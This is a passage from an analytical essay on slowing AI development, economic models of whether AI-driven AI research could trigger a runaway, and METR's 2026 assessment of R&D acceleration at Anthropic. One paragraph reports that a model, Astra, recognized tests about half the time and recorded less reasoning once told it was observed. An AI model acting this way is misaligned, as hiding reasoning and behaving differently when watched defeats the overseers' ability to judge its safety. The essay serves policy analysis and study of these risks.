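Rivals can't restrain each other for long if neither can tell what the other is doing. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes this problem among companies, where any that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to those that don't. Even if they all want a slowdown, none wants to go first. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could loosen its rules if a rival released a dangerous system without such protections. This is the copying strategy from the second game, which can reduce safety as easily as it can increase it.

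Pacing also requires a way to measure the pace. According to thezvi, OpenAI has proposed using a model's perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so a falling figure means the model is improving. But companies also make models more capable through later training and better software around them, and those gains may not lower perplexity.

Checking whether a model is safe is harder still. When evaluators examined OpenAI's Astra, it recognized that it was in a test about half the time, and it wrote down less of its reasoning after they told it that someone was reading. According to 80,000 Hours, the evaluators said they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that lets development continue once a model passes its tests is therefore no more reliable than those tests.

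Delaying AI can also harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a writer who works at OpenAI but speaks for himself warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to policies that hold back biomedicine and ignore the harm to economic growth and national security. He supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, and objects only to treating every use of AI in AI research as a step towards losing that control.

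Whether delaying AI would save lives overall depends on what the extra time achieves. About 60 million people die each year. If faster AI progress would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would, by a rough estimate, lead to six million more deaths. A year of safety research would save as many people on average if it cut the risk of human extinction by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is a small reduction if Hinton's estimate is even close to right. But if the year produced no useful research, or a less careful rival used it to catch up, the delay would cause those deaths without reducing the risk. Fewer people would die if the restrictions applied only to new frontier models, since doctors and scientists could keep finding uses for existing ones.

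The third objection is about who would hold the power to stop AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also said that established companies would write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the second complaint but not the first. Mowshowitz accepts that pacing gives some group the power to steer everyone's future, and says this is a reason to design that power carefully. That is reasonable, but Google or a president would have reason to seek control of any agency strong enough to stop Google.

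The same suspicion exists between countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants China to accept limits while the United States stays ahead and keeps advanced chips from it. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto Romero. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which is the same reasoning as in the first game.

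China's complaint changes the second table. Both tables give each state 0 when both hold back, which assumes that an agreement would leave them equal. Suppose instead that it preserved an American lead and left China two units worse off. China would then lose two units by keeping the agreement but only one, on average, by building alone, so it would build even if it trusted the United States completely and feared the machine as much as Grace does.

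## Would AI that improves AI set off a runaway?

How much a country could gain by winning an AI race depends partly on what happens once AI systems do AI research. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, a lead of a few months could become enormous. If improvements get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, progress will slow and rivals will have time to catch up. Economists study this question with a model they first developed for human researchers.

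### The model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995. Applied to AI, its main equation is:

dA/dt = k L^a A^(1−b)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of compute (the hardware and processing that developers use to train AI, run it and carry out experiments). L is the amount of research labour, and k sets the overall pace. The exponents reflect two things that slow research down:

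- a reflects duplicated effort. If a is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.
- b reflects ideas growing harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once A is four times as large.

With a fixed human workforce, the percentage growth of A falls whenever b is above zero. To keep A growing steadily, L^a has to rise in proportion to A^b, so each doubling of the workforce supports a/b doublings of A. Researchers call a/b the returns to research effort, or r. In the example, r is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

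If AI systems do all the research, the workforce grows whenever the software improves. The amount of labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = CA, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = k C^a A^(1+a−b)

With compute held constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + a − b. The exponent p is above 1 when a is greater than b, or equivalently when r is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce. If r is above 1, that is more than enough for the next doubling to take the same time, so the doublings get closer together. They get further apart if r is below 1. In the example, p is 1.3, so making A four times as large raises percentage growth by about half. With a fixed human workforce, percentage growth would have halved.

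Ord uses r for the exponent p, while most other authors use it for a/b, as here. The two quantities always cross 1 at the same point, but they usually differ elsewhere.

Other fields have very different values of r. In data from Bloom and colleagues, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, r is below 0.4. But those figures count spending on equipment as well as people, and a software runaway would have to work with roughly the equipment it started with.

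The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, within a range of 2 million to 200 million. Chan and colleagues assume that a system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

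### Estimates of r

The research group Forethought argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Much of the argument since then has relied on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a timetable:

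1. On average, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Percentage growth therefore rises in proportion to A^0.39. Each doubling of A makes growth about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
3. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace at which better software has doubled the efficiency of training.
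5. The nine doublings take 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + ... months, or about 17 months in all.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. If the series continues, A becomes infinite less than two months later, so the model must break down before then.

The timetable is also very sensitive to the difference between a and b:

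| a − b | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 0.39 | 17 months |
| 0.2 | 2.6 years |
| 0.1 | 5 years |
| 0.02 | 24.5 years |
| 0 or less | Never |

The data aren't good enough to choose between these rows. The 90% ranges for r in the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values at which progress fades.

The average for a is also suspicious. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. Most likely, the researchers were also getting more compute. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years of rapid growth in compute, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves large models but does relatively little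 for small ones.

Ho and Whitfill examine this problem themselves in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of the article, the effective returns fall to about a third of the original estimate, below 1, when compute is taken into account. This is because compute supplies about two-thirds of the research effort in this version of the model, so doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises total effort by only about 26%. Progress would accelerate only if the original r were above 3, which is higher than any of their central estimates.

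Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as giving it better tools. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers, so their result depends on which papers they count as part of a field. They also measured training efficiency, but the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on how efficiently the models run.

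A small group of people has produced most of this work. Whitfill also co-wrote two of the papers discussed below, and Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote both Chan and colleagues' paper and the main paper on hardware. Their papers often reach different conclusions, which is encouraging, but when they agree, it's partly because they use the same model and the same few estimates.

### Compute for experiments

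However many AI researchers there are, they still need chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute. They used the elasticity of substitution, the measure that Nordhaus applied to labour and capital. With compute held constant, the condition for explosive growth depends on it:

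| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1: labour replaces compute easily | a is greater than b |
| Exactly 1 | a, multiplied by labour's share of research effort, is greater than b |
| Below 1: labour replaces compute poorly | b is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

If b were below zero, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they think a runaway in software alone is plausible only if labour can easily replace compute.

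The evidence comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used so much more of it that pay became a smaller share of the total cost. This suggests that compute and researchers can easily replace each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

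But researchers may need larger experiments as the models grow. A test that was useful for a model in 2018 might reveal little about one in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. The price of each such experiment had risen faster than researchers' pay, yet pay became a smaller share of the cost, which suggests that the companies couldn't do without the experiments. This time the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

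The same 27 observations therefore give opposite answers, and neither is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. This keeps the number of large experiments each company could run constant over a whole decade, although that number is one of the quantities they wanted to study. They took the ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of training.

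Whitfill and Wu say their results stay much the same when they change the method. But when they calculate compute prices another way, the first elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

Even an elasticity below 1 can leave room for a large increase in speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a value equivalent to about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of "God-like" AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute start out equally important, the maximum speed-up in this kind of model is 2^(s/(1−s)), where s is the elasticity:

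| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | Almost none |

At 32 times the present speed, ten years of progress would take less than four months. That would be an intelligence explosion by most definitions, even though the speed would still be finite. At twice the present speed, governments would have a difficult few years but could probably still follow what was happening.

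Much depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI systems might learn to do this better. More efficient software alone doesn't close the size gap between experiments and full-sized training runs, because it makes the compute for both go further by the same proportion.

A shortage of training compute could also hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing unless T also rises.

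### Data and the work AI can't do

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text for training is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided the problem by letting models attempt tasks and checking the results automatically. The same approach suits much of AI research, since a system can change a training method and test whether the next model learns faster. In biology, the check might be a laboratory experiment that takes months.

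A runaway could be very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI might become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics while improving much more slowly at running a hospital. Ord similarly doubts that the resulting system would have to be better than people at everything, even if software efficiency went to infinity.

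Some parts of AI research may also be hard to automate. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies here, but the maximum speedup rises as AI takes over more tasks, from ten times when AI can do 90% of the work to 100 times at 99%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. This result comes from a model, and nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

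Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help much more with some parts of AI development than with others, causing "growth spurts" that then stall. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process ends up needing no compute, the total falls by only half. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, a better version can be at most twice as fast.

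Another weakness of the assumption that L = CA is that it treats many poor researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, in such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If a system can't recognize a promising idea, a million copies of it may be no better at recognizing one than a single copy.

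If this objection is right, a runaway is less likely while AI systems are mediocre researchers. But it could become more likely later, since a system with better judgment might be worth more than any number of its predecessors. Chan and colleagues list this as one reason r could be higher than the estimates.

### The time each cycle takes

A training run for a leading model can last three months or more, and nobody can use the new model for research until it has learned something. The standard equation leaves out this delay. It treats growth as continuous, with each small improvement immediately helping to produce the next one.

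Ord shows how much difference the delay makes. Take dA/dt = A^2, with A starting at 1 and time measured in cycles of three months. In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite at the end of the first cycle. If each improvement takes effect only when a cycle ends, A grows like this instead:

| Months | A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 42 |
| 12 | 1,806 |
| 15 | 3,263,442 |

This eventually outgrows every exponential, but A is finite on every date. A stays finite under any growth rule as long as the cycles can't get shorter than some minimum length, because each cycle adds a finite amount and only a finite number of cycles can take place before any given date.

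Infinitely many cycles can fit into a finite time only if their lengths shrink toward zero quickly enough. If the first takes three months and each one takes half as long as the last, they all fit into six months. If the nth cycle takes 3/n months, the cycles still shrink toward zero, but their total time grows without limit.

Whether repeated cycles of improvement produce an asymptote depends almost entirely on how quickly the cycles shorten. If they shorten quickly enough, adding the same fixed amount each time will produce one, but otherwise even an enormous gain in every cycle isn't enough.

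Without delays, growth that outpaces every exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote requires an unusual equation, such as dA/dt = A log A. That equation could apply if A measured the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number, perhaps because they learned a little from each other. Kurzweil preferred it because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Once Ord includes delays, faster-than-exponential growth normally has no vertical asymptote.

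He thinks the cycles will almost certainly reach a minimum length. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, finding a better training method can take months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of useful improvements. He therefore considers this sequence plausible:

1. AI takes over more of the research and the cycles get shorter, so percentage growth rises.
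2. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth continues as a much faster exponential.
3. AI approaches some limit, and growth levels off.

The middle phase could still be overwhelming. Capability that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, while capability that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold. Ord also points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which doesn't change the shape of the curve, would bring many of the same dangers.

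*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit once research is fast enough. It uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is below 1, the effects of each improvement weaken from one cycle to the next. The number can rise above 1 without AI reaching any particular level of ability, and can fall again as research gets harder.

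In the same model, if companies share their improvements, the reproduction number for the whole industry can be above 1 even when it is below 1 for each company. A regulator who checked each company separately could therefore miss a runaway across the industry.

### Better chips and more money

All of these calculations hold compute constant, which is reasonable for a few months but not for several years. If better AI also leads to more compute, the workforce CA grows faster than A. For example, if C rises by about 41% every time A doubles, progress accelerates when r is above two-thirds, rather than above 1.

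Davidson and colleagues model two ways that AI improving AI could set off a runaway. Advances in one field can help researchers in another, as when better software helps engineers design chips. AI can also raise economic output, which pays for more research. In their simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to growth to infinity within six years.

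These loops make diminishing returns in software research a weaker reason to dismiss an explosion. But they take longer, because they require new factories and power stations. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the timescale for loops other than algorithmic progress at five to 20 years, compared with a few months for AI improving its own algorithms.

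Slower loops give people more opportunities to interfere. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The companies pay for much of their expansion with investors' money, so the economic loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as what it earns now. A financial crash could interrupt the loop even if the technology stayed the same.

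### A threshold of 15%

The most useful part of Cunningham and colleagues' paper is a threshold that companies could measure. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues consider this a necessary condition for an intelligence explosion driven by software. It holds when the product of three quantities is above 1:

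- The first is the return to research. This is r, with compute counted as part of the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year.
- The second is how much a more capable model raises research productivity, for which they have almost no direct evidence.
- The third is how much more efficient software raises capability. They estimate it at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests.

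With these values, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort must also double to keep the next doubling on schedule. The 4.5-point gain therefore has to double the amount of research, which means about 15% more research for each point. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which matches a 9% gain compounded over 16 points. To reach the threshold, the staff would have needed to be more than nine times as productive.

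Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only a little over 4%. But both numbers are averages since early 2025, and the value of a point has probably been rising, because a model that can complete a whole experiment is worth much more to a laboratory than one that can finish a line of code. The latest point could therefore be worth well more than the average, even if the estimated average is too high.

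The threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of annual growth in software efficiency range from less than threefold to tenfold. If the true figure is tenfold and research inputs only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would already exceed it. But research inputs may be growing faster than they used to, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

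Based on the central figures, AI progress had not become self-sustaining. This is the best available estimate, but a weak one. Even without being self-sustaining, progress can speed up for as long as companies keep adding compute and research staff, and both are still growing.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't prove that a runaway had begun either, since the gains might come from a growth spurt that soon stalls. Ord warns that nobody can confirm or rule out growth towards an asymptote from measurements over a limited period, unless they already know the form of the equation. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would outgrow every exponential without ever reaching an asymptote, but many people would probably conclude that it was heading for one.

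Better data could still narrow the range considerably. The companies know how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI systems to do research, but Cunningham and colleagues say there are no public figures for what they spend on running those systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such spending, along with how much of the research AI does.

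## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, got to see some of Anthropic's private figures during an eleven-week stay at the company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

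The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work, and its staff disagreed about parts of the evidence.

### How METR made the estimate

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

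The main figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Estimates of how much growth has sped up depend heavily on when the faster period is taken to begin. In Anthropic's own estimates from April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times the earlier rate, if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5. If it began one model later, with Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times the earlier rate. The higher figure is based on so little data after the break that one very good model determines the result.

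METR had more recent models, including three that Anthropic had trained between July and October but not released, but its estimate still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered whether this number was lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

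The unreleased models matter a great deal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR said its own figure was higher because it had added data from newer models. Anyone who tracks only the models that companies sell, as most governments do, may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

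Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker one to hide detailed estimates of the acceleration, which METR also had to limit, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating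 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Companies can make faster progress without any help from AI, most simply by spending more on training. In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in Anthropic's scores was a single data point and might have come from an unusually and unsustainably large increase in training compute. METR later examined the internal figures and said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

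A new method can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. People developed those models, mostly before AI could do much research. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, but that AI's share has grown since.

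Anthropic may also have been catching up. If it grew unusually slowly for a leading company between 2023 and 2025, a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't determine how much AI contributed. Their finding can be consistent with METR's, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments while its training compute grows at the same rate as before.

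So the 80% figure is a judgment about what remained after METR ruled out training compute and allowed for everything else. The direct evidence for it comes mainly from Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

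What they meant by "productive" is also unclear. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain strictly. Anthropic would have to be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers such a gain very unlikely. An engineer might report the same number but mean only that they finished a piece of code in a quarter of the usual time, which is a much weaker claim.

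Yet even a twelvefold gain in the strict sense would not make the whole company twelve times as fast. In one version of the last section's research model, compute supplies two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third, so multiplying labour by 12 multiplies total effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. A fourfold gain would multiply it by about 1.6. An enormous personal gain is therefore compatible with METR's modest-looking figure, though agreement between one self-report and one rough model is weak evidence for either.

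### Anthropic's own threshold

METR's figure of two is also a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Markus Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the confidential report's indicators.

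The next month, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, it told prospective investors in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's report came out within days.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. As she explains the policy, there are two conditions:

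1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
2. It is plausible that this comes from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's central estimate roughly meets both, but it doesn't show that AI alone has doubled the pace. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.7 times if the overall figure is 1.9. Someone who requires a sustained doubling caused by AI can therefore accept METR's numbers and still say that Anthropic hasn't reached it.

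The baselines differ too. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had a year of unusually fast progress before then, the ratio under its policy would be lower than METR's.

This makes Anthropic's earlier denials defensible as a matter of definition, but they were still misleading. A reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" would not have guessed that the private estimate was so close to 2. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't show whether the acceleration is above or below a factor of 2, and a safety rule that takes effect at exactly 2 will always leave room for this argument.

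### What the companies count

Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at this level rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

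A share of the work is difficult to convert into a speedup. If AI finished that 26% instantly and people did the rest one task at a time at their old pace, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, if the 26% is largely work that wasn't delaying anything else. Anthropic also used AI to help rate the AI's contribution, a weakness it acknowledges, and no other company uses the same scale.

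The amount of code written is a worse measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but it calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI systems write long programs easily, and somebody has to review them.

OpenAI said in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose what to research. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

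OpenAI has published data that help show how often AI succeeds at research tasks. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Systems that need this much help may still be very useful, particularly if thousands of them work through the night, but they are not yet doing the research alone.

### Tasks inside the laboratories

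The best argument that AI is much less capable than its test scores suggest uses the same data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam examines time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. On METR's tests, the horizon at 80% success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

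Naam explains that forecasters extend the trend using a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index have corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. A gain of 15 points in a year would therefore double the horizon three times, making it eight times as long. At twice that pace, the horizon would double six times in a year, making it 64 times as long. Using Anthropic's version of the index, Todd estimated that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

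For work inside the companies, Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's published figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible instructions and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters infer from the index are 33 times his OpenAI figure and 41 times his Google figure.

Part of this gap comes from the people in the comparison. METR timed generally skilled programmers, who had to learn their way around each problem. An expert who already knows the code might finish up to ten times as quickly. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam acknowledges this adjustment but argues that it isn't enough.

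The rest probably comes from how people choose test questions. Benchmark tasks must include everything the system needs and have answers that a computer can mark as right or wrong. But a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week or a preference nobody wrote down. METR warns of the same problem in its report, since Anthropic's index also concentrates on results that are easy to verify.

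A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. A quantity that doubles every four months makes up a hundredfold shortfall in fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years. So Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied.

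Four months of data from one company is weak evidence. The tasks may also have changed along with the models. Researchers who trust a system more will give it vaguer and more difficult jobs, so its success rate can stay flat even as it becomes more useful. They may also stop giving it tasks it does badly, which would inflate its success rate. Still, these figures come from the work that has to speed up for a runaway to begin, so they are more relevant than another test score.

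Naam and METR disagree less than they seem to. A system with a 16-minute horizon at 80% success can speed up a researcher even though it can't replace one. Suppose an experiment takes a person eight hours, and an AI system sets it up correctly half the time. If the researcher can tell within an hour whether it worked, trying the AI first takes five hours on average: one hour of checking, plus a 50% chance of eight hours of work. That is 1.6 times as fast, even though the system fails half the time. This is consistent with METR's interviews, in which Anthropic's staff said that AI helps mostly as an assistant.

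The saving disappears if checking takes as long as the work, as it sometimes does for original research. Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering and wrote their own papers, but the original authors rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

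Two cases are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Both companies have also released stronger models since. But the pattern is plausible and matches what METR found at a much larger scale. AI has become good at carrying out research but is still weak at deciding what is worth doing. McCandlish also takes METR to conclude that AI on its own can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

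METR still thinks there is a considerable risk of further acceleration. It found no sign that a shortage of data, compute or new algorithms would stop progress at Anthropic within twelve months. This would weaken the argument that a lack of compute for experiments will hold back AI research, but METR isn't confident in the finding. Its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it learned more, and Anthropic removed the details. A doubled pace also doesn't mean that progress has crossed the 15% threshold and become self-sustaining, because Anthropic's compute was still growing.

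### Forecasts for 2027 and 2050

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded immediately to METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that the report implied AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, that much acceleration had a probability below 4% in the group's most aggressive forecast.

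They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the best human researchers without any. Their methods give somewhat different dates:

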